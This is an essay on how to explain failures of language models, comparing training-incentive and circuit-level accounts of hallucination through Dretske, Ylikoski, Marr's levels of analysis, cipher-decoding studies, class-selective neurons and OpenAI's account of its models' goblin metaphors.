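In 1988 the American philosopher Fred Dretske distinguished two kinds of cause that people cite when they explain behaviour. When a thermostat turns on the furnace in a cooling room, the drop in temperature is the triggering cause. The structuring cause is whatever explains why the drop makes the thermostat turn on the furnace rather than, say, open the garage door. Dretske (2004), in *Psychological vs. Biological Explanations of Behavior*, defines structuring causes as events that cause a triggering cause to produce its effect. He also gives the example of a computer, where moving the mouse triggers the cursor's movement, and the hardware and programming are the structuring causes. He wanted to show that what an animal's inner states represent can help explain its behaviour, even though biological events trigger that behaviour.

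Dretske's distinction helps separate an incident from the tendency behind it. When Claude 3.5 Haiku credited Andrej Karpathy with a paper he did not write, the question containing his name was the triggering cause. But the distinction does not separate training from circuits. One can explain why the thermostat controls the furnace by pointing to the wires between them or by saying that an electrician connected them, and both explanations give a structuring cause. Training corresponds to the electrician and the circuit to the wiring, so two people could both want the structuring cause of a false answer and still be asking different questions.

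### The argument and the contrasts behind it

The argument for complementarity is that both accounts of a neural network's failure can be true because they answer different questions. An incentive-level account explains how a model acquired a tendency to guess, while a constitutive circuit-level account explains what that tendency consists of. A complete answer to either question can leave the other open. Someone with a full record of the data and the scoring rules could show why guessing scored higher than declining, without knowing whether a familiar name or something else switches off the refusal. Similarly, a full map of the circuit might not show whether the default refusal came from human ratings or from written examples of refusals.

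Even if the two accounts answer different questions, a particular claim about training could conflict with what researchers find inside the model. An answer to one question can leave the other open and still rule out some answers to it.

Siegel and Craver speak of one phenomenon that has two explanations. They report a suggestion from the philosopher Stuart Glennan that the two explanations may instead explain different things, since the popping of their balloon is an event and the expansion of heated gases is a regularity. They reply that a regularity can have both an etiological and a constitutive explanation. Ylikoski could answer that how a regularity came about and what it consists in are already two things to explain. How we count them makes little difference to complementarity, since either way an account of how kidneys evolved does not explain how their parts work together.

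For Ylikoski, the contrast is what people *should* have in mind when they ask for an explanation, even if they don't, and stating it often splits a research question into several smaller ones. For example, "Why does the model give confident false answers?" splits into at least four questions.

| Explanation | What it explains | Difference it cites | What it takes for granted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | The base model came to invent birthdays rather than give only correct ones | Many birthdays appear once in the training text rather than many times | The model matches its training data closely |
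| Grading | Guessing survived later training rather than disappearing | Benchmarks give nothing for "I don't know" rather than some credit | Developers choose their methods partly by benchmark scores |
| Familiar-name circuit | The finished model tends to answer rather than decline when it knows a name but not the fact | "Known answer" features suppress the refusal rather than leaving it on | The rest of the network, and a question asked in conversation |
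| Trigger | The model named a paper on this occasion rather than declining | The question mentioned Karpathy rather than Batson | The same model and the same kind of question |

Pretraining explains how a tendency originated, and grading explains why it persists. Ylikoski counts both as matters for causal explanation. The circuit explains the tendency itself. The contrast between guessing and declining is not enough to distinguish these questions, because it appears in the explanations by grading, circuit and trigger alike. We also have to say whether the alternatives are events or capacities. Ylikoski remarks that an event and a property are hard to conceive as alternative values of one variable, so "the model acquired the tendency rather than having a different one" is not a well-formed contrast, since acquiring a tendency is an event and having one is a property.

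### Same training, different mechanism

If the two questions are independent, one answer should be able to change while the other stays the same. The table gives a case for each combination.

| | Same mechanism | Different mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| **Same training** | Two runs on the same data and rewards end with the same circuit for declining | Two runs on the same data and rewards, from different random starting weights, end with different circuits for declining |
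| **Different training** | Two developers use different data and rewards, and both models decline unless a name is familiar | Two developers use different data and rewards, and only one of the models relies on familiar names |

Networks trained with the same data and rewards can develop different circuits, and networks trained with different data and rewards can develop the same circuit. Knowing the training therefore does not necessarily let us infer the circuit, or the reverse.

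Some evidence supports the second of these cases. Ferrando and colleagues found features for known and unknown names in models other than the one Lindsey and colleagues studied, and those models were trained with different data and methods. This evidence fits the case only approximately, since all of these models learned to predict text, and similar features do not guarantee that the whole circuit is the same. The best illustrations here of identical training producing different circuits come from biology. Mayr reports that breeders and students of natural selection repeatedly found that separate lines of organisms responded to the same selection pressure at different rates and with different side effects.

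He also cites an experiment in which two species of flour beetle lived together in sifted wheat flour until one displaced the other, as always happens there. At 29 °C and 70% humidity, *Tribolium castaneum* won 55 of 66 trials and *Tribolium confusum* won the other 11. At 34 °C and the same humidity, *castaneum* won all 30. Trials under the same conditions thus had different winners, and *castaneum* usually won at both temperatures. The experiment is about outcomes rather than mechanisms, but it shows that a correct description of the conditions may not determine the result of a single run.

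The independence depends on how much detail "same training" includes. Two runs that share their starting weights, the order of their examples and every random choice during training should end with the same weights and therefore the same circuits. A complete training record would then fix the mechanism, although many histories could still lead to the same finished weights. But incentive-level accounts cover data, objectives and rewards, and leave out the random starting weights. Even with a record that fixed every weight, researchers would still have to examine the network to find out which weights matter to a refusal.

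### Distinct without being separate

Ylikoski distinguishes two easily confused claims about causal and constitutive explanations. He accepts the *distinctness thesis*, which says that they are different kinds of explanation because they track different sorts of dependence. He rejects the *separateness thesis*, which says that every explanation is either purely causal or purely constitutive.

Ylikoski's main evidence against separating causal from constitutive explanation comes from gene knockout experiments. Researchers disable one gene in a mouse embryonic stem cell and look for differences in the adult. They explain a capacity of the adult animal by a part of the system at an early stage, so both the capacity and the part bring in a constitutive element, but the dependence between them is causal and takes time. A comparable experiment on a neural network would disable a component early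 in training, let training continue, and test which capacities the finished model lacks. An explanation based on the result would mix the incentive level and the circuit level. Ylikoski does not regard such hybrids as a third basic kind of explanation, because one can analyse them into causal and constitutive steps.

The two accounts are complementary as long as the distinctness thesis holds, meaning that they answer different questions. A good answer to one question then does not make an answer to the other superfluous, even when one study pursues both. Gao and colleagues, for example, looked for neurons that predict false answers and then asked whether those neurons were already present before later training. If complementarity also required separateness, a single knockout experiment would refute it.

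Advising researchers to keep the two questions separate would also be a mistake. Tinbergen wanted biologists to distinguish his four questions and to integrate the answers. Taborsky writes that behavioural ecology, which grew out of the question about survival value, neglected this integration for roughly its first thirty years. Its practitioners long believed that knowing a trait's function was enough to understand the trait. AI researchers could make the same mistake if those who study training and those who study circuits each ignored the other's question.

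### Whether the view protects weak explanations

A defender of one account can answer a criticism by saying that the two accounts answer different questions, but this reply is legitimate only when the criticism concerns the question the other account answers. If someone complains that the grading argument fails to identify any neurons, a defender can fairly reply that it was never meant to explain what happens inside the model. The same reply would not work if a developer rewarded a model for admitting ignorance and the model went on guessing as often as before, because that result concerns the effect of rewards, which is what the grading argument is about.

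Each account therefore needs evidence suited to its own question. For an incentive-level account, researchers have to show that changing the data or the rewards changes the tendency. For a circuit-level account, they have to show that changing the features changes the answers, and on more than a few selected prompts. Even a true account can explain very little. Mayr doubted the value of saying only that a given factor was one of a complex set of interacting causes, and attributing a failure to the training data is often an explanation of this sort.

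Mayr's defense of evolutionary explanations applies less well to weak accounts of neural network training. He argued that the theory of natural selection explains a great deal without making reliable predictions, so a failed prediction need not count against an explanation. But a developer can train a model again with one reward changed, at least if the model is small enough to make this affordable, whereas nobody can rerun the evolution of warblers without winter.

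Separating the questions also limits what each account can be said to explain. Siegel and Craver defend mechanistic explanation against the philosopher Michael Rescorla, who had argued that its proponents unfairly dismiss Bayesian models of perception. These models describe how perception depends on the light reaching the eye and on expectations formed by experience. Siegel and Craver agree that such a model can help explain why someone perceives a green circle on a given occasion. They deny that it explains why the visual system conforms to the model, because there the model only describes what needs explaining. By the same standard, someone who defends the grading argument as a claim about training history cannot also present it as an account of how a model produces a false answer.

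### If constitution is a kind of causation

Philosophers disagree about how deeply the two kinds of explanation differ. Gillett (2020), in *Why Constitutive Mechanistic Explanation Cannot Be Causal*, describes a dominant view, which he calls neo-Causalism, on which every explanation of a particular fact or event by real relations in the world is causal. He thinks this is a fundamental error because the activities of parts do not cause the activity of the whole they make up. He considers it plausibly a category mistake to treat that relation as causal, or even as similar to causation. Ylikoski also denies that constitution is causation, but he draws a less stark contrast and calls them "two sides of the same causal coin".

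The two accounts would be complementary even if Gillett were wrong and constitution turned out to be causal. In Dretske's example, the cold room is the triggering cause of the furnace coming on and the electrician is a structuring cause, but they are not rival explanations. Similarly, the incentive-level account would describe causes that operated during training, and the circuit-level account would describe causes that operate when the model answers. They would still answer different questions, about earlier and later parts of one causal history.

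## The view that incentives and circuits are levels of one explanation

Explanations based on incentives and on circuits may address different questions and still be parts of a single explanation. David Marr's levels of analysis run from the problem a system solves down to its physical parts, and some cognitive scientists apply them to language models. They put the training objective at the top level and circuits at the bottom, so the two accounts describe the same system at different levels of abstraction.

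### Marr's cash register

Marr's best-known example is a cash register. The top level of explanation, which he called computational, covers what the register computes and why. The register adds prices because addition matches what people expect of a bill. Buying nothing should cost nothing. The total should not depend on the order in which the cashier rings up the goods, or on whether the customer pays for them together or in two piles. Buying something and returning it for a refund should leave the customer where they started. These expectations correspond to the rules of zero, commutativity, associativity and inverses, which together make up the theory of addition (*Marr's Levels of Analysis*, a teaching page from the University of Edinburgh). Multiplying prices would not meet these expectations, because a single free item would reduce the whole bill to zero.

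The algorithmic level concerns how the register represents numbers and what steps it follows. The register might use decimal digits, add the least significant ones first and carry whenever a column adds up to more than 9. The implementation level concerns the wires and transistors that perform these steps. A child with a pencil can follow the same procedure, and a register that works in binary reaches the same totals by different steps.

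Marr defined the top level in *Representing Visual Information* as "what is being computed and why", but people who borrow the scheme often keep only the "what". He mentioned just two levels there, the theory and the algorithm, and an earlier version that he wrote with Tomaso Poggio had four, so the exact number matters little. The "why" matters more for neural networks, because incentives are meant to supply it.

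### Incentives at the top and circuits at the bottom

Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) make the fullest case for this arrangement in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*. They compare a language model to a flying bird. Aerodynamics determines what any flying animal has to achieve, different species achieve it by different patterns of flapping and soaring, and muscles, bones and feathers produce those movements. For a language model, the top level contains the training objective, which is mainly to predict the next piece of text. The middle level contains the model's representations and procedures, which researchers can infer from its mistakes, much as psychologists do with people. The bottom level contains its neurons and circuits.

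The main reason to start at the top level is that people know it best. A psychologist has to guess which problem human memory evolved to solve, whereas a language model's developers wrote its objective. Researchers can therefore work out what a good solution would look like and predict the model's behaviour before examining its internals. They can also use that solution to identify the model's errors. For instance, GPT-4's probability judgments about related events systematically break the rules of probability. Researchers then need the lower levels to explain such errors.

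This claim is stronger than the claim that the two explanations are complementary. Answers to different questions might have little to do with each other, but descriptions of one computation at different levels must be consistent. If a cash register adds, a procedure that gets sums wrong cannot be a correct description of its algorithm.

### Predicting failures from the training objective

The best evidence for starting at the top level, with the training objective, comes from failures that researchers predicted from that objective. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, call their approach teleological, from the Greek word for a goal. Autoregression means predicting the next word from the words before it. They reasoned that a system trained to do this would be sensitive to how probable a text is, even in tasks where probability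 should not matter.

One such task is decoding a shift cipher, which replaces every letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "Stay here!" becomes "Fgnl urer!". Anyone who knows the shift can decode any message, however odd, by counting back that many places.

A language model looks for the output that is most probable given the input. By Bayes' rule, that is the output with the highest value of

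P(input | output) × P(output)

The first factor measures how well a candidate message fits the coded text, and the second measures how probable the message is on its own. A perfect decoder gives the first factor a value of zero for every wrong message, so the second makes no difference. An imperfect decoder gives some wrong messages a value above zero, so the second factor can affect the answer. Suppose the first factor is nine times as high for "their names were chanted" as for "their names were changed", but the second is twenty times as high for "changed". The model then gives the wrong answer more than twice the probability of the right one. GPT-4 made this substitution in one of the tests.

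McCoy and colleagues tested five models on eleven tasks. With a shift of 13, GPT-4 correctly decoded 51% of messages that were probable sentences, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?", but only 13% of improbable strings of words. Accuracy also depended on how common the shift was. People use a shift of 13 to hide spoilers in online forums, and it is over a hundred times more common on the internet than a shift of 12, although the two are equally hard to undo. GPT-4 decoded at least half the messages with shifts of 1, 3 and 13, the three most common, and under 3% with any other. It decoded one message with a shift of 10, about a doctor of humanities who founded a university, as the opening of Hamlet's "To be or not to be".

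The predictions were specific, and most of them held in several models. But the experiments varied only the messages and tasks, not the training. McCoy and colleagues acknowledge that any system that models the distribution of text would probably be sensitive to the probability of word sequences, whether or not it learned by predicting the next word. The results are therefore better evidence that the statistics of the training text shape a model's mistakes than that next-word prediction does.

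### What happened with reasoning models

These percentages are out of date. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and developers have since trained models to reason at length before they answer. OpenAI released a preview of o1, an early model of this kind, in September 2024. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) gave it some of the same tasks in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*. The preview decoded 92% of the most probable messages and 47% of the least probable. On probable messages it did about equally well with shifts of 12 and 13, but on less probable ones it still did worse with 12, the rarer shift. It also tended to produce more hidden reasoning when the answer was improbable.

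The researchers consider this consistent with their approach, since o1's training rewarded reasoning but probably also included a lot of next-word prediction. That is plausible, but it makes the approach harder to test, because few results would count against it if one objective can explain whatever improved and another can explain whatever did not. The researchers could make a sharper prediction by specifying in advance how much of the sensitivity a given amount of reward-based training should remove.

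In *Strategy-Induct*, Chen, Huang and Chen (2026) later tested OpenAI's o3-mini, a small reasoning model from early 2025, with a plain step-by-step prompt. It decoded between 94% and 98% of coded words across all 25 shifts, while the older GPT-4o decoded 80%. The test shows that rare shifts had become much easier, but its words came from the most probable group in the dataset, so it doesn't show how well the model handles improbable answers.

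Invented words are harder to decode than English ones. In *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, Musawi and Lu (2025) found that, with a shift of 3, GPT-4o decoded every text made of English words but only 28% of those made of invented words. QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, decoded none of the invented texts. It often rechecked its answer because the result was not English, and ran out of space before giving a final answer. DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, decoded the one invented text they tried but failed in all five attempts to encode it.

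All of these failures fit the claim that training on ordinary text makes models favour ordinary text, but they may come from different algorithms. Musawi and Lu suspect that GPT-4o had memorized how certain English words look in the common cipher. Under the Bayesian argument, the model instead applies the cipher imprecisely and fills the gaps with likely words. In QwQ-32B, the preference for English seems to have entered when the model checked its work. McCoy and colleagues suggest that o1's bias might arise as it writes or as it chooses between lines of reasoning. A top-level account covers all these cases but does not distinguish between them, which is why Marr's scheme needs the lower levels.

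### Two ways of applying the levels

Researchers who use Marr's levels for neural networks apply them to different things. Hamrick and Mohamed (2020), in *Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning*, apply them mainly to the learning process. One of their examples is DQN, a system that learned to play Atari video games from the screen and the score. At the computational level, its goal is to choose actions that maximize reward. They place Q-learning, a procedure for improving estimates of how much future reward each action will bring, at the algorithmic level, and the network's design, settings and software at the implementation level.

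Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, object that this leaves out what the trained network itself represents and does. Q-learning changed the weights, but the finished network picks moves by a different procedure, which nobody wrote down. Without tools for looking inside, we could only say that the network's representations are lists of numbers and that its algorithm is to pass them through the layers, which is true of nearly any network. Davies and Khakzar therefore apply the levels to the trained model. We learn what it represents from research on features, and what operations it performs on those representations from research on circuits.

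"The algorithm" can thus mean the procedure that trained a model or the procedure the model follows. Classifying each part of the two accounts of hallucination by level and, separately, by time removes this ambiguity.

| Level | Learning process | Finished model |
|---|---|---|
| **Computational** | Kalai and colleagues: a model that matches its training text will make errors about rare facts, and guessing scores better than declining | The model answers questions about familiar names and declines others, which works well if it usually knows the facts about people whose names it knows |
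| **Algorithmic** | The procedure that adjusts the weights, which Kalai and colleagues describe only in general terms | Lindsey and colleagues: declining is the default, and "known answer" features suppress it |
| **Implementation** | The network's design, the training settings and the software, on which neither account depends | Gao and colleagues: particular neurons whose activity predicts false answers |

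The incentive-level account lies mostly in the top left of the table, and the circuit-level account lies on the right, in the lower two rows. The accounts therefore differ in time as well as in level. A scheme that puts incentives at the top and circuits at the bottom merges these differences and makes it easy to overlook the top right cell, which covers what the finished model computes and what that computation is good for. The distinction between etiological and constitutive explanation corresponds to the table's columns, and either kind of explanation can draw on more than one of Marr's levels.

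Hamrick and Mohamed mention Poggio's proposal to add learning to the hierarchy as a further level, which would at least give training history a place in it. But learning has its own goal, procedure and implementation, as their DQN example shows, so it seems better to analyse it as a second system than as another level of the first.

Even within the learning process, the data, objectives and rewards do not all belong at the top level. McCoy and colleagues follow the psychologist John Anderson, who characterized the problem that a mind solves by its goal, its environment and its computational limits. They therefore count the training text and even the network's design as part of the problem. Hamrick and Mohamed instead assign the network's design to implementation. In an example about predicting which hospital patients will deteriorate, they put the collection and encoding of the data at the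 algorithmic level. They expect readers to dispute such classifications and welcome this because it brings out assumptions. Such disagreement also means that placing incentives at the top level is partly a choice about how to describe training.

### Suiting a task and having a history

Marr's top level explains why a computation suits its task, but the reasons it is suitable need not be what caused it. Addition suits shopping even if the shopkeeper found an old adding machine in a laboratory and put it on the counter. The suitability of addition is part of the machine's history only if it influenced how the machine was made, for instance because an engineer rejected designs that got bills wrong. Natural selection can give the suitability of an animal's behaviour this causal role, which is how Mayr and Tinbergen could connect what a behaviour is for with how it evolved, and training can do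 the same for neural networks.

Two chatbots could both decline to answer whenever their chance of being right is below 75%, but for different reasons. The first learned to do so from rewards that deducted three points for a wrong answer. The second guesses freely, but an engineer added a filter that withholds its doubtful answers because the company's lawyers asked for one. The same top-level account fits both, since declining below 75% is the best policy under that scoring rule, but the rule helped cause only the first chatbot's behavior. Telling the two apart requires evidence about how each came to behave as it does.

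*Embers of autoregression* relies on history in this way even though it frames its explanation in terms of goals. McCoy and colleagues compare a language model's odd failures to human back pain. The mammalian spine evolved to lie parallel to the ground in animals that walked on four legs, and walking upright strains it. The spine's suitability for four-legged walking helps explain back pain only because our distant ancestors walked that way. Similarly, the objective helps explain a model's mistakes with ciphers only because training used it. They warn that explanations based on goals can be incomplete or misleading in biology, and they do not expect to explain every property of language models this way.

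Training also does not guarantee that the model computes what the objective rewarded. It responds only to the model's outputs on the examples it meets, so if two computations give the same outputs on those examples, the rewards cannot favour one over the other. Critics of DQN complained that it did not really know what a ball or a paddle was in the game Breakout. Hamrick and Mohamed point out that its objective was to score points, not to learn about objects. A network could score well by tracking the ball, or by reacting to patterns of pixels that happen to accompany good moves.

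The familiar-name circuit may be another example. Suppose that later training rewarded Claude 3.5 Haiku for answering when it knew the fact and for declining when it did not. A model that checked only whether the name was familiar would do nearly as well, because familiar names usually come with known facts. The question about a paper by Karpathy is one of the cases where the two checks give different results. Someone who inferred the model's top level from its rewards alone would say that it checks whether it knows the answer, and would be wrong about the case that needs explaining.

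One could reply that the objective sets a standard. A cash register with a sticking key is still supposed to add, so we call its wrong totals failures to add. Ku and colleagues similarly treat departures from the ideal solution as matters for the lower levels. This is reasonable if "what the model computes" means what it ought to compute. To learn what it does compute, researchers have to test the model, especially on inputs unlike those in its training.

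### Where the algorithm ends and the implementation begins

The two lower levels, algorithm and implementation, are easy to separate in a cash register because engineers chose the algorithm first and then built a circuit to carry it out. In a neural network, training adjusts the weights directly and the algorithm emerges with them. Ku and colleagues grant that neural networks blur the line between the two levels, and that some explanations may cross it. Circuits, for example, are hard to place. Ku and colleagues list them under implementation, whereas Davies and Khakzar treat discovering circuits as a way to find a model's algorithm.

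A description of an algorithm could be true of a network with different parts, which gives a practical way to tell it from a description of an implementation. "Decline unless the name is familiar" could be true of many models, so it describes an algorithm. A list of particular neurons in a particular model describes an implementation. The diagrams by Lindsey and colleagues fall between the two, because they simplify one model's features into a readable procedure that did not predict the result of every intervention. Unlike a person adding on paper, who either carries the one or doesn't, a network may follow such a procedure only approximately.

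A constitutive explanation therefore covers both lower levels. At the algorithmic level, it describes how simpler capacities, such as recognizing a name and suppressing a refusal, combine into the capacity to answer or decline. At the implementation level, it identifies the parts that have those capacities.

### Does the top level explain anything by itself?

Philosophers disagree about whether a top-level account explains anything until someone has filled in the levels below. Marr thought that it contributes something the lower levels cannot. In *Vision* (1982), he disagrees with the neuroscientist Horace Barlow, who had treated the activity of nerve cells as the ultimate basis of perception, and replies, "You cannot understand stereopsis simply by thinking about neurons". Stereopsis is the perception of depth from the slightly different images in the two eyes, and it requires matching points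 in one image to points in the other. Many matches are possible, but two facts about the world narrow them down: a point on a surface is in only one place at a time, and surfaces mostly vary smoothly. Favouring matches that respect these facts gives the right depth because the facts are true. A complete wiring diagram might show that the brain favours such matches, but it would not show that the facts are true.

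In *Marr's Computational Level and Delineating Phenomena*, the philosophers Oron Shagrir and William Bechtel give the top level, which Marr called computational, a more specific job. They argue that it establishes what a mechanism is for, which researchers have to know before they can look for the mechanism. On their reading, Marr wanted to redirect the search for mechanisms, not replace it. For example, someone who took GPT-4's task to be decoding alone would look inside it for a faulty letter-counting procedure, while someone who started from text prediction would look for competition between the cipher and what people usually write.

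David Kaplan and Carl Craver set a stricter standard. They hold that a model in neuroscience explains a phenomenon only to the extent that its variables correspond to parts, activities or properties of the mechanism, and the dependencies between those variables correspond to causal relations in the mechanism. If only some of these correspondences are known, the model is at best a sketch of a mechanism, with gaps. A model with no such correspondences may still describe or predict the phenomenon, but it does not explain it.

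By this standard, the Bayesian formula in *Embers of autoregression* is at most a sketch of how GPT-4 decodes a cipher. McCoy and colleagues did not look inside the model for anything that corresponds to the formula's two factors, and a model that had memorized common coded words could make many of the same mistakes. Calling the account teleological does not supply the missing evidence. Kaplan and Craver's objection seems right for any claim about how the model works.

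This objection has less force against the claim that GPT-4 decodes a shift of 13 better than a shift of 12 because its training text contained far more examples of a shift of 13. That claim is about the model's history, so its variables have to correspond to events in training rather than to parts of the network. It has a different gap. To fill it, researchers would have to train two otherwise identical models, one of them on text in which the shift of 12 was more common, and check whether that model decoded the shift of 12 better.

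## The view that training history comes first

Some researchers think that nobody understands a failure until they know how training produced it. For GPT-4's trouble with rare ciphers, that would include knowing whether it came from the training text. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, that asking why a model gave a certain output on a certain input is useful, for instance to a company that has to vouch for its product, but fundamentally limited as science. They consider it more scientific to ask why the model developed the behaviour at all.

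### Cuckoos and tailbones

Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models change during training and co-wrote *Position*, uses the term "interpretability creationism" for studying the inside of a model only in its final state, as if it had always been that way. Her article *Interpretability Creationism* (The Gradient, 2023) illustrates the problem with cuckoos. For centuries, Europeans thought that a cuckoo's egg honoured the bird in whose nest it appeared, because the bird fed the cuckoo chick even more eagerly than its own. The bird really did feed the chick this way, but it is hard to recognize that it was being tricked rather than being a gracious host without considering how the cuckoo's habits evolved.

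She objects that researchers who find a tidy pattern in a finished model tend to assume that the model uses it. As in evolution, the pattern may instead be vestigial, like the human tailbone, which has lost its original function. It may have been a necessary step towards something else, as sensing light had to come before complex eyes. Or it may be a side effect that never had a function. Language models change a great deal during training, from something like a table of which words tend to follow which to a system that handles grammar, so remnants of the early stage could easily survive.

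Interventions on the finished model help, but Saphra doesn't think they are enough. In Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*, she imagines researchers switching off a neuron and ruining a model's French. The neuron may just interact strongly with the rest of the network, so that disturbing it causes many kinds of damage and the researchers measured only one. Training history offers a further check, because a structure responsible for an ability should arise together with it. In one type of language model, a particular internal structure formed just before the model improved rapidly at difficult grammar.

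She had nearly made the creationist's mistake herself. Her co-authors had trained text classifiers repeatedly and found that the finished models fell into clusters, which coped differently with unfamiliar text. Some runs seemed to have become trapped in a worse solution, but they might just have been slower and might have joined the better cluster later. The team could not tell which from the finished models, so it examined checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through training. Models at the centre of each cluster became more firmly attached to it as training continued, which supported the idea that runs were becoming trapped, although some models did move to the better cluster.

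Saphra concedes that watching a model train is still only observation, and that causal claims require interventions. She also concedes that some claims need no history. People knew that eyes see and hearts pump blood long before they knew about evolution, and researchers can establish that a neuron is active when some property is present from the finished model alone. She asks only that anyone who analyses a trained model repeat the analysis on several earlier checkpoints.

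### Neurons that respond to one class

Her favourite example comes from networks that sort photographs into classes such as cats and lorries. Many neurons in the early and middle layers of these networks respond much more strongly to one class than to the others. Several teams had switched such neurons off in trained networks and found that overall accuracy barely fell, which is evidence against the natural conclusion that a network uses its cat neurons to recognize cats.

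Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, argue that switching neurons off is a poor test. It removes a neuron from a network that learned to work with that neuron in place. If several neurons do the same job, removing any one of them will look harmless. And the test can't show whether the network had to learn selective neurons in the first place. They therefore intervened on training. They gave each neuron a selectivity index,

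SI = (a − b) / (a + b)

where a is the neuron's average activity for the class that excites it most and b its average activity for all the other classes. The index is 0 for a neuron that responds equally to everything and 1 for a neuron that responds to a single class. Training a classifier means reducing a measure of its errors. Leavitt and Morcos subtracted α times the network's average index from this measure, so a negative α penalizes selectivity and a positive α rewards it. They trained 20 networks from different random starting weights at each value of α.

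| Network and image set | Selectivity | Accuracy on new images |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | Cut from 0.35 to 0.22 | Rose from 51.6% to 53.6% |
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | Cut from 0.35 to 0.12 | No detectable change |
| ResNet20, CIFAR10 | Cut by a factor of about 2.5 | No detectable change |
| ResNet20, CIFAR10 | Cut by a factor of about 20 | Fell by about 2% |
| VGG16, CIFAR10 | Cut by a factor of 5 | Fell by 0.5% |
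| VGG16, CIFAR10 | Cut by a factor of 10 | Fell by about 1% |

Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy in all three networks, and in ResNet18 a strong reward brought it down to about 25%. Leavitt and Morcos also checked that the penalized networks had not merely moved their selectivity from single neurons to combinations of neurons. The word "harmful" in their title fits extra selectivity in all three networks, but the selectivity that networks learn by themselves was harmful only in ResNet18 and mostly unnecessary in the other two.

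To find out why networks learn class selectivity, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, followed a larger network, ResNet-50, through 90 epochs, or passes through its training images. Selectivity rose sharply during the first epoch. In the early and middle layers, it then fell quickly over the next few epochs and settled at a lower level. Switching off selective neurons in these layers did more damage in the first epochs than later, at least in two of the three groups of layers, but switching off random neurons did even more damage at every stage. In the last layers, where the network determines the class, selective neurons remained important throughout.

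The researchers then applied a heavy penalty on selectivity in the early and middle layers, starting at different times. Networks penalized from the beginning were significantly less accurate for the rest of training, while those penalized after one epoch or later did about as well as networks without the penalty. If the researchers lifted an early penalty after a few epochs, the network took more than 20 further epochs to recover. They speculate that at the start, when a network's layers all behave much alike, the later layers rely on crude class detectors in the earlier ones, and that the detectors lose this role as the network develops. They say that nobody yet knows how the early detectors help.

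These results support Saphra's view, but not quite as she states it. She told Quanta Magazine that preventing a network from developing selective neurons improves its performance, and Biderman and colleagues write that such neurons damage performance. In these results, a mild penalty on selectivity helped one network and made little difference to others, while a heavy penalty from the first epoch did lasting harm. The neurons are useful early in training and remain after they stop being useful.

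Researchers already suspected from finished networks that the neurons did little, because switching them off had little effect. The training experiments explained why the neurons were there and showed that they had once been useful. The case shows that a finished network can contain prominent parts that contribute little to its performance, but it does not show that researchers need the training history to discover this.

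### A short recipe for a complicated result

Another argument for starting with training is that people can understand it more easily than they can understand the trained network. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, observe that fewer than a hundred lines of code can define a network that learns to recognize objects. Students learn how such code works and can use it to build other systems. After training, the network has millions of weights, and although they describe it completely, we still can't say how it tells a cat from a dog.

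Lillicrap and Kording base their argument on how far a description can be shortened. There are 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe, but three rules are enough to avoid losing. Nobody has found a comparable set of rules for the board game Go. People have long tried to distil the game into books, but any short list of rules leaves out much of what a strong player needs. Recognizing objects seems to be like Go. People know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that clowns carry them and that a famous song mentions red ones, and they couldn't derive these facts from a principle. A network that deals with such a world has to store a great many facts like these, so its weights may have no short description that still works. Lillicrap and Kording conclude that researchers should concentrate on objectives, learning rules and architectures. They think neuroscientists should likewise study how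 the brain learns before asking how it works.

The argument is better suited to explaining success than failure. Two models can have the same objective, learning rule and architecture, yet only one invents birthdays, because the other saw the birthdays more often in training. The difference is then in the data, which Lillicrap and Kording concede nobody can communicate compactly either. The short recipe is easy to understand partly because it leaves out the data, which many failures depend on.

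A trained network may still have parts worth describing. Even if a full working description of the network would be impossibly long, a description of one failure can be short, as the account of the familiar-name circuit is. Lillicrap and Kording wrote before most of the research on features and circuits in language models, and they allow that researchers might find a useful language for describing trained networks.

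### Patching a model and preventing a failure

Biderman and colleagues base their case more on what we can do about failures than on how well we can understand them. They think AI developers work like filmmakers who "fix it in post", leaving problems on the set to be corrected in editing. When OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 drew mostly white men for requests such as "CEO", the company secretly added words such as "Black" or "female" to users' requests. This made the pictures more varied but didn't change the model's tendency. After Google's photo software labelled Black people as apes, Google eventually switched off its recognition of primates.

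A patch of this kind covers only one model and the cases its makers thought of, while an explanation of how training produces a failure applies to every model that the same training would produce. Biderman and colleagues propose measuring this kind of understanding by three increasingly difficult abilities: predicting a property of a model before its training ends, correcting the training partway through, and designing training that gives a chosen property from the start. They consider none of the three sufficient, since someone can predict by extending a curve without knowing what produces it.

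They acknowledge that the field is far from the third ability. Suppose a developer wants an image generator to show women in each profession at the rate given in official employment figures. Matching those rates in the training pictures does not achieve this, and no known method does. Developers can often identify an imbalance in the data that contributed to a bias without being able to say what bias a different balance would have produced.

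Biderman and colleagues accept that a deployed system may need an immediate patch, but they argue that the failure is likely to return, in a different form or in the next model, if nobody finds out where it came from. OpenAI published an example of this in 2026.

### The goblin investigation

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explained why the company's models had started to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. Users had collected examples, and Mother Jones' *Sam Altman's ChatGPT Couldn't Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) reprinted some of them, including the remark that ovens are "filthy little goblins". The failure was harmless, which may be why OpenAI described it in such detail.

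OpenAI first noticed the habit in November 2025, after it released GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was too familiar in conversation, and the company began to check for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the word "goblin" in a few responses asked colleagues to include it in the check. They found that "goblin" had become 175% more common in ChatGPT's responses since the release and "gremlin" 52% more common, which did not seem alarming at the time.

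A few months later, mentions of the creatures increased with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI looked at where they appeared. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and one option, "Nerdy", added a standing instruction before the conversation to be playful, undercut pretension and enjoy the strangeness of the world. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins, a rate per response nearly eighty times that in the rest of ChatGPT. OpenAI reasoned that a general internet trend would have spread the word more evenly.

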